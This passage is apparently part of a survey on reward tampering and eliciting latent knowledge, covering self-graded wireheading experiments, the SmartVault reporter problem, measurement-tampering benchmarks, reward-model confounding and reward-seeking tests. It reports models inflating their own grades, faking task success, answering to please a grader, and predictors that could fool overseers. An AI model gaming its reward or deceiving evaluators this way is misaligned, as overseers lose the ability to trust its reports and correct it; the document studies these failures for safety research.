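These results describe ideal agents and don't show how trained systems behave. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) called for more realistic versions of the delusion box, preferably with the box as a natural part of the environment. Developers create such a version when they ask a language model to evaluate its own work, as they increasingly do.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarising news articles in a sentence. They used three versions of the training. In the first, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third,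 the model's grade was its reward.

A simple calculation predicts the result. A top grade always earns a reward of 1, while an honest grade earns a lower average, say 0.2. The model can give itself a top grade in the next round whatever it does now, so each honest grade lowers its total reward by 0.8 on average.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to nearly 1.0 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With outside grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries, but by only about 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn both to do a task and to inflate its grades.

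The models also overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward, so more than half of the exaggeration on this task can be explained without an incentive. The accuracy figure is also an imperfect measure of quality, because it measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, and a good summary in different words scores badly.

The experiment also does not show that the models wanted reward. If reward reinforces behaviour, as Turner argues, we would expect inflated grades just as much as if the models pursued reward deliberately. The result does show that training can find the shortcut when it is a single, easy step. Removing the grade from the reward took away the pressure to inflate it, but Africa and Ting caution that this may not be enough for models that understand their situation, which might inflate their grades to influence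 whether their developers deploy them.

### Tomatoes and a bucket

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted nine older gridworlds into text and had language models play them. Tomato Watering is the closest to the delusion box. The agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but there is also a bucket that makes every plant look watered. The observed reward counts the plants that look watered, while a hidden score counts those that really are.

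| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Three of the four models scored much higher on observed reward than on watering. But the prompts gave each model only the grid, its own symbol, the four possible moves, and its recent observations and actions. Çağatan and Zhao didn't mention tomatoes, the reward or the purpose of the bucket, so that the models couldn't simply recall the well-known test and behave safely. A high observed reward therefore can't show that a model was choosing reward over the task, since the model had been told about neither. GPT-5-mini might have gone to the bucket because it looked like a destination.

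The scores can be misleading. In another of the games, which tests whether agents resist being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao tested whether the missing instructions mattered in Boat Race, where the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles but is supposed to complete laps. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. The Thinking version scored 48.42 without that instruction, so they conclude that vague instructions weren't the main cause. Yet the instruction closed slightly more than half of the gap between the two models. They ran this test on one model in one game, and didn't repeat it in the tomato game.

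They also trained smaller models on the observed reward. In Boat Race, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over one arrow, earning about 22 points while their hidden score ended near zero. The models found this trick so early that they never tried a full lap. This is stronger evidence than the results from untrained models, because these models had scored badly on both measures before training. But the trick isn't tampering, because it exploits a badly chosen reward without changing the process that computes it. None of the current-reward or belief-based designs would have prevented it.

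### A user who makes a mistake

Three of the gridworld designs collect the diamond only because the user's correction is right. If she mistakenly sets rocks to +1 and diamonds to −1, the agent that ignores changes to its aim passes her and collects both rocks. The direct learner does the same if it trusts her, and so does the counterfactual agent if it correctly predicts her mistake. Each earns −2 per step by her actual preferences, without having tampered with anything.

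Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that removing the incentive to tamper does not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function. On the board, the designers had to choose only two signs, and they still got both wrong. If the agent learned its own model of the world, the designers would also have to specify what in that model counts as a diamond.

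## A diamond in a vault: goals stated in human concepts

An agent that computes its reward from its own beliefs needs something in its model that represents the diamond. Wentworth (2020) points out in *The Pointers Problem* that it may have nothing of the kind, because "diamond", "friend" and "happy" are variables in people's models of the world, and a machine may model the world differently. Yet people want their friends to actually be happy, whatever anyone's model contains.

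### Wanting what nobody observes

Wentworth studies an idealised person who reasons perfectly. Suppose Ana is one. She has a causal model with variables X, and she chooses the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | do(a)]

This is her expected utility, where do(a) means that she brings about the action herself. She observes only a few of the variables, such as the light reaching her eyes. Her utility depends mostly on latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people, which she has to infer. It depends on their true values, just as Soares's operator wanted a friend to actually be safe.

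Ana can even care about people she has never thought of. Her model works like a program that runs a subroutine only when it needs the result, so she calculates just the parts that bear on her choices. Suppose her utility is c + w × h, where c is the quality of her coffee, h is the happiness of a stranger she will never affect, and w is how much she cares about him. Her reason to walk to the café instead of staying at her desk is

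E[c | do(walk)] − E[c | do(stay)]

Because h is the same either way, the stranger drops out of the calculation. Even if an observer watched Ana for a lifetime, w = 1, w = 0 and w = −1 would all fit her behavior equally well. A machine that learned her values this way and later gained influence over the stranger would have no evidence about whether to help him.

Some of Ana's variables may not correspond to anything real. If she values the happiness of ghosts, she wants the ghosts themselves to be happy. Persuading her that they are would not give her what she wants, and a machine can't make them happy because ghosts don't exist.

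The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the world or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what would make a correspondence correct. Wentworth thinks that some concepts do have a counterpart. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps to predict others, so even an alien could discover the pattern. When a concept has no counterpart, a machine that adopts the person's model inherits its wrong predictions, but if the machine uses a better model, the things the person values may not be defined in it.

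### Ranking pictures and ranking plans

A machine could try to avoid the problem by showing people pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. Wentworth imagines that some of these worlds include a genocide in a distant country.

| World | What the pictures show | How people rank it |
|---|---|---|
| No genocide | Ordinary life | High |
| A genocide that reaches the news | Mass graves in news reports | Low |
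| A genocide that nobody reports | Ordinary life | High |

The machine learns from these rankings to keep genocides out of the news. More pictures would help only if they showed the difference between the first and last worlds, and a machine that hasn't yet learned what people care about has no basis for choosing them.

The machine could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those. This would work if people could calculate every consequence, and if their models of the world predicted the consequences correctly and could represent the action. A premodern thinker, for example, could not have ranked a plan for genetic engineering. The meaning of "correctly" is also unclear. People usually measure a model's accuracy by how well it predicts observations, but here the model has to be right about latent variables, some of which may not exist.

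Abram Demski had worked on the same difficulty in earlier posts about "stable pointers to value", which he recalls in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021). He separated an easy problem, in which an agent seizes its own reward button, from a hard one. Designers can solve the easy problem much as with the current-reward agents. In the hard problem, the agent correctly aims at whatever people value but is still unsure what that is. It has a reason to change people so that their values become easier to satisfy, much as the child in the career example chose which parent to ask.

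### Curing depression without the concept

In the 2021 post, Demski argues that Wentworth's title covers several problems. One is that people can't evaluate whole worlds, so even a perfect model of their judgement would favour worlds that merely look good. Another is that behaviour does not identify values, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. He thinks Wentworth is mainly describing ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things a model treats as existing, and a person's values may refer to things missing from the machine's ontology.

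His example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists believe it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. Connecting five symptoms to one hidden cause takes five links, whereas connecting each of them to all the others takes ten. A mind with limited room therefore has a reason to assume a hidden cause whether or not one exists.

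Now suppose people could never hold the ten links in mind, and they ask an AI to eliminate depression. The AI understands every link, but its model contains no variable called "depression". It could try to make people believe depression is gone, which is not what they asked for. It could adopt their simpler model, but it would then treat patients less well than it knows how to. Wentworth suggests treating the two models as languages and looking for the most faithful translation, but Demski objects that there may not be a good one.

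He proposes taking the point of view of the person being helped. Someone who meets a psychiatrist with a Nobel prize for a theory of depression may trust the psychiatrist's judgement of who is depressed more than their own. They don't need to share the psychiatrist's model to think it is more accurate. An AI should likewise use models that, according to people's own beliefs, accurately track the things they care about. The AI's estimates have to match the truth as people conceive of it, not just people's estimates, because otherwise the AI could succeed by fooling everyone.

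This is a reasonable account of success, but people would still need good reasons to trust the AI, and those are hardest to get when it understands far more than they do.

Demski also revises the ghost example, which at first seems to pose no problem because a world without ghosts has no unhappy ghosts. He imagines a society that bases honesty, diligence and family duty on pleasing its ancestors' ghosts. A member who learned that there are no ghosts might keep the duties and drop the explanation, drop both and live for pleasure, or try to work out which duties she would have accepted anyway. A machine might correctly predict which she would do, but she might distrust her own first reaction and want help thinking it through.

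### The predictor and the reporter

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, leave such deep confusions aside and ask about a plain fact. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, and their example is a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. The building has so many sensors and moving parts that people can't operate it, so an AI system does, in three steps:

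1. A predictor takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge whether predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. The system searches for actions whose predicted video would get a good judgement, and carries them out.

Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or alter the camera, and the video would still look good. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must have used the information that the diamond was replaced. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such information when people can't check the answer.

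The obvious approach is to attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter is an extra output that can use all the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train it on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

Let z stand for everything the predictor has worked out, a for the actions, and v(z) for the video it predicts. Two quite different reporters could result:

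direct translator: answer = T(z)

human simulator: answer = H(v(z), a)

T translates the predictor's variables into human ones. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "abroad". T finds the points where the diamond is and looks up which description covers them. H is what a person would conclude from watching the video and reading the list of actions.

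| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it off in full view | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it after clumsily covering the lens | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it and perfectly fakes the video | No | Yes | None that anyone could rely on |

The reporters differ only in the last row, which can't be in the training data because people can't label it reliably. They therefore do equally well in training when the labels are correct. If people mislabel anything, the simulator does better because it copies their mistakes, just as the button explained User2's slips. A system that relied on the simulator would again have a reason to fool the camera.

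### Proposed training strategies and how they fail

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game. A "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a case in which the training would produce a bad reporter. The case only has to be plausible, because they want a method that keeps working however capable AI becomes. Their cases assume that the predictor and the people both reason with probabilistic causal models, but with different variables. They call the task of matching the two models ontology identification.

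One of the builder's ideas is to create cases that fool an observer but where someone else knows the answer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to deceive the people watching, and then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who considers numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. Observers who consider three weaknesses at random miss the exploited one 97% of the time, so a reporter that simulates an observer gets many labels wrong.

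The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels, but it still reasons only with human concepts. If the SmartVault later corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows, the reporter replies that the diamond is safe.

AI assistants could teach people about transistors and whatever else they were missing. But training a future system to predict how proteins fold, for example, might take a fraction of the compute needed to train one that could also explain why they fold that way. People would then fall behind the predictor again, and the reporter could simulate the best-informed people that the compute budget allowed.

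Because better labels aren't enough, Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising features that only a bad reporter should have. The simulator must contain a model of a person, while the translator is more like a dictionary, so a penalty on complexity should favour the translator. But the model of a person stays the same size as the predictor grows. Suppose the predictor describes a room in terms of rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each change makes "How many people are in the room?" harder to translate, until the simulator is simpler than the translator. This may happen sooner if the predictor already models people well, as in the strawberry case.

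Another penalty resembles Yudkowsky's limit on causal depth. The predictor computes some facts before others, and it computes the video last. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, which later rips. An honest reporter can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but a simulator also needs the later calculation of whether the screen will rip on camera. The designers could therefore penalise reporters that depend on the later calculations.

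The breaker responds by describing a careful robber who first rigs the camera so that nobody will ever notice anything, and who steals the diamond only if that has worked. Before he decides, it is uncertain whether the diamond will be stolen, but already certain that people will believe it is safe. A reporter can answer sooner than the honest one by stopping as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If the robber then steals the diamond, this reporter will have wrongly said it was safe.

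Christiano and colleagues thought a penalty on computing time was more promising. The translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to work through a person's reasoning from the beginning. They could not rule out that some set of training questions would make this advantage decisive. Christiano put the chance that a solution that works in the worst case exists at about 50%. When ARC later offered prizes for new ideas, it still had a counterexample to every strategy it had considered, though *Prizes for ELK proposals* adds that such cases may or may not come up in practice.

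### What feedback alone cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn part of this argument into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the value that the agent itself considers most probable:

P(Y = answer | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = y | what the agent observes), for every possible value y

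The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which people can't see. So they can't reward honesty directly, only answers that seem right to the evaluator.

Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. This generalizes the point about mislabelled examples.

Their main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, such as an engineer who judges simple computer programs correctly but would miss very subtle faults. If the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that perform perfectly in training, it may produce one that gives the answers the engineer would give, including the mistaken ones, so perfect feedback in training can't guarantee an honest agent.

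The theorem doesn't give the probability of a bad outcome. It also wouldn't apply to a method that somehow preferred honest agents, and ARC's penalties were meant to create that preference. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers share the same variables, so there is no ontology mismatch. This assumption is the most informative part for the pointers problem, because it means the simulator is a danger even for a machine that divides up the world exactly as people do.

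### The hope for shared concepts

Wentworth's remark about trees suggests a hopeful reply to the ontology problem. If "tree" and "diamond" help any mind predict the world, a good enough predictor will probably have them too. Researchers call such concepts natural abstractions. Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to define them mathematically as natural latents. Roughly, a natural latent accounts for all the information that the parts of a system carry about one another, and an observer can work it out even when some parts are missing. The temperature of a gas in a sealed box is an example, because a thermometer gives the same reading in any corner.

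The survey page *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field occupies the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. It lists *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Huh, Cheung and colleagues, as related work. That paper found that as image and language models improve, they increasingly agree about which inputs resemble each other. This is some evidence that good predictors converge, but two models could agree on overall resemblance without either having a single variable for "the diamond is in the room".

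*The Pragmascope Idea* proposes a more direct comparison of what two networks have learned, using small changes to their training data. Even if the experiment worked, it would not show how to split that knowledge into individual concepts.

*A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) criticises the field's choice of examples. Wentworth and Lorell usually discuss gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness, which matter more for human values. The post proposes a wider set for testing the mathematics, including balls in general and a particular ball called Bluey, oranges, an enclosed gas, dogs and a particular dog called Fido, monogamy, and consciousness. It is a plan for future work and reports no results.

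The post also mentions Yudkowsky's worry that an AI might not share any of people's reflective concepts, and Charlie Steiner's worry that there will be too many candidate concepts for human values. In the comments, one reader doubted that even "chair" is natural, because stools and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Another asked whether someone who sets an ant trap is being dishonest. Most people would say no, because they don't think of themselves as communicating with ants, and a machine far more capable than people might see people the same way.

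The hope therefore looks strongest for physical objects such as diamonds and weakest for the moral concepts that people most want a machine to have. Even if it were borne out, the human simulator would remain a problem, because "what people will believe" is also a very useful concept for predicting the world. A good predictor would probably have both this concept and "the diamond is in the room", and the trainers would still need a way to select the right one.

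### Detecting false measurements

Several researchers have tried to find the right concept inside trained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sketches a way to do this using the reasons behind a prediction. The diamond normally appears on camera because it is in the vault, so a prediction that it will appear for some other reason is suspect.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built test cases for such ideas in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. In one of them, the vault is a list in a Python program that starts out containing a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. The program then measures how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest object is, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when it prints the list. In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but an equally hard rock remains, so the hardness measurement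 still passes. The protector has rewritten the other two measurements so that they always pass.

The researchers trained a network to predict the measurements, using 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In a tenth of the untrusted examples, all three measurements passed even though the diamond was gone. A detection method then had to use the network to tell real successes from fake ones, without any true labels for the untrusted examples. Its score was the probability that it would rate a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing would score 0.5.

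One method looks for traces of failed tampering. If two measurements pass and the third fails, somebody has probably tampered with them. The method trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to recognise such disagreements. Researchers hope the probe will also detect tampering that makes all three measurements pass.

Four methods clearly beat simple baselines on the vault programs. The paper's text and summary table conflict on whether those methods came close to a model trained on the true labels, so it is unclear how much room for improvement was left. In a second task, GPT-4 wrote stories in which an AI with a profit target sometimes planned to deceive an auditor instead of earning the money. The probe for failed tampering did best but was far from perfect, and one baseline tended to rate the faked successes above the real ones. In a third task, judging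 whether programs that pass their tests are correct, the special methods did no better than the baselines.

These experiments imitate ARC's problem fairly well, but the researchers wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so no model was trying to avoid detection. The best method learns from failed tampering attempts, and a skilled tamperer might leave none.

### Looking for truth without reliable labels

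Other methods look for a general representation of truth inside the network. Contrast-consistent search does this without labels. It takes a claim, adds "yes" to one copy and "no" to another, and looks for a direction in the network's internal activity along which the two copies get confident and opposite values, as they should if the direction represents truth. Easy-to-hard methods train a probe on questions that people can answer, in the hope that it also works on questions they can't.

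Researchers had reported good results with both. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) suspected that the test data had been too convenient. For *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, they made it harder in three ways and ran experiments with the language models Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

They began by adding distractions to school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt included a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the model. Nearly all the methods sorted politicians' statements and other public comments by political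 leaning, even when the researchers prompted for factual correctness.

The result about the agreeing character applies directly to the vault. Like truth, "somebody believes this" gives opposite values to a claim and its denial, so consistency alone does not distinguish what is true from what a person thinks.

The second challenge was lopsided data. A company that searches for malicious code will find that almost all its examples are harmless. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75 at ranking safe commands above malicious ones, on the same kind of scale as before. A probe trained only on which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with the 70B model and 0.67 with the 8B model. Surprisingly, training on such a narrow task transferred to this one, and the gap suggests that it transfers better in larger models, though this is only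 one comparison.

Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics with political opinions that have no agreed answer. A good method would assign high confidence to answers about the mathematics and low confidence to answers about the opinions, but with every method that didn't use true labels, confidence was almost as high for the opinions. Combining several probes, or combining labelled easy questions with unlabelled hard ones, helped in some tests but not others.

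These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may do better. But developers would use such methods mainly where they have no correct answers to check against, so they might not notice a failure until it did serious harm.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use the differences between better and worse evaluators. During training, the model learns what evaluators of varying quality would accept and which quality applies to each example. After training, developers ask it for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator, hoping it will continue the trend beyond any evaluator it has seen. The trend doesn't determine how the model will extrapolate, because a model that simulated ever more thorough people would also fit it. Such a model would find all 100 weaknesses in the camera's software but miss the attack on the transistors.

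## Language models trained against reward models and graders

Developers often use human preferences to train a language model in two stages. People compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will choose. The language model then practises writing answers that the reward model scores highly. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its signal travels along this chain:

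what people want → their choices → reward model → language model

The reward model may learn to reward a feature that merely tends to accompany good answers. Even if the reward model is right, the language model may learn to pursue the score itself. For programming and mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with automatic tests. "Grader" here means anything that scores the language model's output.

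### Fitting a reward model to choices

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person gives each answer a hidden reward r. The probability that they prefer answer y to answer y′, given question x, is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the network's estimates of r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising

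loss = −Σ log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

Choices between answers to the same question show only how those answers compare, because adding the same number to all of their rewards would fit the choices equally well.

The reward model must score answers that nobody has compared, so developers need to know what people would choose if shown different answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as causal inference, the reasoning used in drug trials. The question and the two answers are the treatment, and the person's choice is the outcome. Each person would make some choice for every possible pair of answers, but the data includes only their choices for the pairs they saw.

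Three assumptions are enough to infer average choices for the other pairs:

- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown that question and those answers.
- No hidden confounding: which texts people see is unrelated to how they would judge them.
- Positivity: every combination of question and answers has some chance of appearing.

No data set could satisfy the third assumption for all possible texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead make two weaker assumptions, that rewards depend only on a limited set of features, such as truthfulness and length, and that every combination of those features can appear. The features of the prompt matter too, since a summary should usually be more concise than a story.

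### When the correct answers are also the long ones

Suppose people choose a correct answer over a wrong one 90% of the time and don't care about length. In all 1,000 of their comparisons, the correct answer happens to be the longer one. If the reward model gives an answer *a* points for being correct and *b* points for being long, the data determines only the sum:

a + b = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

| Points for correctness | Points for length | Predicted chance that the long, correct answer wins | Preferred when a short answer is correct and a long one is wrong |
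|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | 90% | The short, correct answer |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 90% | Neither |
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% | The long, wrong answer |

This is the same ambiguity that a learner faced when it watched Ana walk to the café, with one equation for several unknowns.

Now suppose that in 20 of the 1,000 comparisons the correct answer is the shorter one. These comparisons determine a − b. If people choose the correct answer in 18 of the 20, the reward model gives length a value of zero. But there is a 13% chance that they choose it in 16 or fewer. If they choose it in exactly 16, a − b is ln 4, or about 1.4, so correctness is worth 1.8 points and length 0.4. A language model trained on these scores would gain 0.4 points by padding an answer.

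Collecting 500 comparisons of each kind would reduce the standard error of *b* from about 0.38 to 0.11. The developers would need nearly 13,000 comparisons from the original mixture to achieve the same precision.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect on real text. They used UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers with scores for several qualities, and defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They built training sets of 15,000 comparisons in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees. The reward model received the texts and the choices, but not the scores.

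| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar comparisons | Accuracy when the two qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. Conflicting comparisons are harder even without any correlation, probably because the two answers' rewards are closer together, so only the fall in accuracy from 64.5% to 57.8% is due to the correlation. If the differences in quality follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the qualities conflict in a fraction 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π of comparisons, which is half when ρ is 0 but only 14% when ρ is 0.9. The correlation across UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so ordinary data is already in the range where accuracy suffers.

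An ordinary test set would hardly reveal the problem. Accuracy on similar comparisons fell by less than two points.

### Who is asking

People often write the questions whose answers they judge, which can break the assumption about confounding. Suppose doctors ask 90% of the questions about rare diseases and choose a technical answer over a plain one 80% of the time. Patients ask the other 10% and choose the technical answer 30% of the time. The technical answer wins 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of these comparisons. A reward model that is given the question but not who asked it will favour technical answers for these questions, although patients prefer plain ones 70% of the time. More data from the same mixture of people would not correct this.

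If the developers assigned questions at random, the reward model could no longer treat the doctors' preferences as a property of the question. It would still average over the two groups unless its input specified which group the answer was for.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied confounding with a data set in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The first group mostly asked for assistance, while the second tried to provoke harmful answers. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for how each comparison would have gone under the other objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often the type of question matched the labeller's objective, then tested the reward models on cases where the two did not match.

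They compared an ordinary reward model with two that reflect the causal structure. The "multihead" model encodes the text in one shared part of the network and scores it for each objective in a separate part. The "adversarial" model adds a network trained to predict the labeller's objective from the shared encoding, and training changes the encoding to make this prediction fail.

| Questions that match the labeller's objective | Ordinary | Multihead | Adversarial |
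|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The better designs scored a few points higher than the ordinary model when the training data contained some mismatched cases, and slightly lower when it contained none. Changing the data had a larger effect, improving the adversarial model by about ten points between the last row and the first. All three models also had access to each labeller's objective, which developers usually don't know.

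### A spoon behind the patient's head

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) had already shown in robotics that a reward model can fail badly despite high accuracy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, they trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons each, then trained simulated robots to maximise the learned rewards.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
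|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the feeding examples, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model could therefore predict preferences from the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. A robot that minimised this difference moved the spoon behind the patient's head. The reward model gave this behaviour an average score of 277, compared with 124 for a robot trained on the true reward, so the first robot had optimised the learned reward well.

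High accuracy on the comparisons did not reveal the problem because training the robot changed which situations occurred. Few of the comparisons showed a spoon behind a head, but the robot searched for whatever scored highest and found it in those situations. A language model does something similar when it finds a kind of high-scoring answer that the labellers never saw.

Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. The reaching robot's true reward depended only on its distance from the target and the effort it used, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds. Tien and colleagues found that performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs. Removing them is harder with language, because an answer's length and tone are part of the text the reward model has to evaluate.

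### Comparisons designed to separate features

Developers can create informative comparisons instead of waiting for them to turn up. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest generating pairs of answers that differ in one feature, choosing comparisons where the reward model's predictions are least certain, and asking people to explain their choices.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a version of this that first creates pairs of answers differing mainly in one feature that ought to matter. Since an edit that improves accuracy may also add length, the method then creates neutral pairs by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question and labelling the result a tie. If the reward model has learned to reward bullet points, these ties train it not to do so when an answer is irrelevant, though it may still do so when an answer is relevant.

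*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) changes the network instead, dividing its internal representation of an answer into features that affect preferences and features that only correlate with them. One test added the same flattering opening to 80% of the preferred answers in a data set and 20% of the rejected ones. The method's scores were much less sensitive to length and flattery than those of strong existing reward models. In mathematics, those existing models were strongly biased against long answers, so developers can't assume that length bias always favours padding.

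Designed pairs can separate only the features that somebody thinks to vary, and they don't correct errors that the labellers share, such as mistaking plastic strawberries for real ones.

### A coin at the end of the level

A trained system can also learn the wrong objective from a perfect reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged enemies skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

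Every reward in training had been correct, but the agent earned the same points whether its goal was to reach the coin or to run to the end. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had not distinguished colour from shape, so the network and the training algorithm determined the choice.

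Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to collect it wherever it was.

Researchers can separate a coin from its usual location by moving it and still rewarding the agent for reaching it. Separating a task from a grader's verdict is harder because the two differ only when the grader is wrong, and then a model that pursues the verdict earns more reward than one that pursues the task. When the grader is right, the two models behave alike and earn the same reward, so adding more of these cases doesn't help.

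### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two kinds of model apart without a faulty grader. The study, a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. If researchers could change only that belief, a reward-seeking model would change its behaviour and a model that pursued the task would not.

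Stating the grader's preference in a prompt sometimes reveals reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But capable models may recognise such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example and wrote its code in the style users preferred.

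The researchers therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat some claim as true. The documents concerned harmless points of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a compact "comprehension" or a longer loop. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, with about 4,600 documents for each side.
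2. Train one copy of the model on them.
3. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = rate when the grader wants comprehensions − rate when users want them

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences over the grader's would have a negative gap.

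The documents never show an AI system acting on these preferences, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. They always describe the grader's preferences as conflicting with someone else's, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may conclude that users like it too. Early trials confirmed this. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law requiring comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it used comprehensions.

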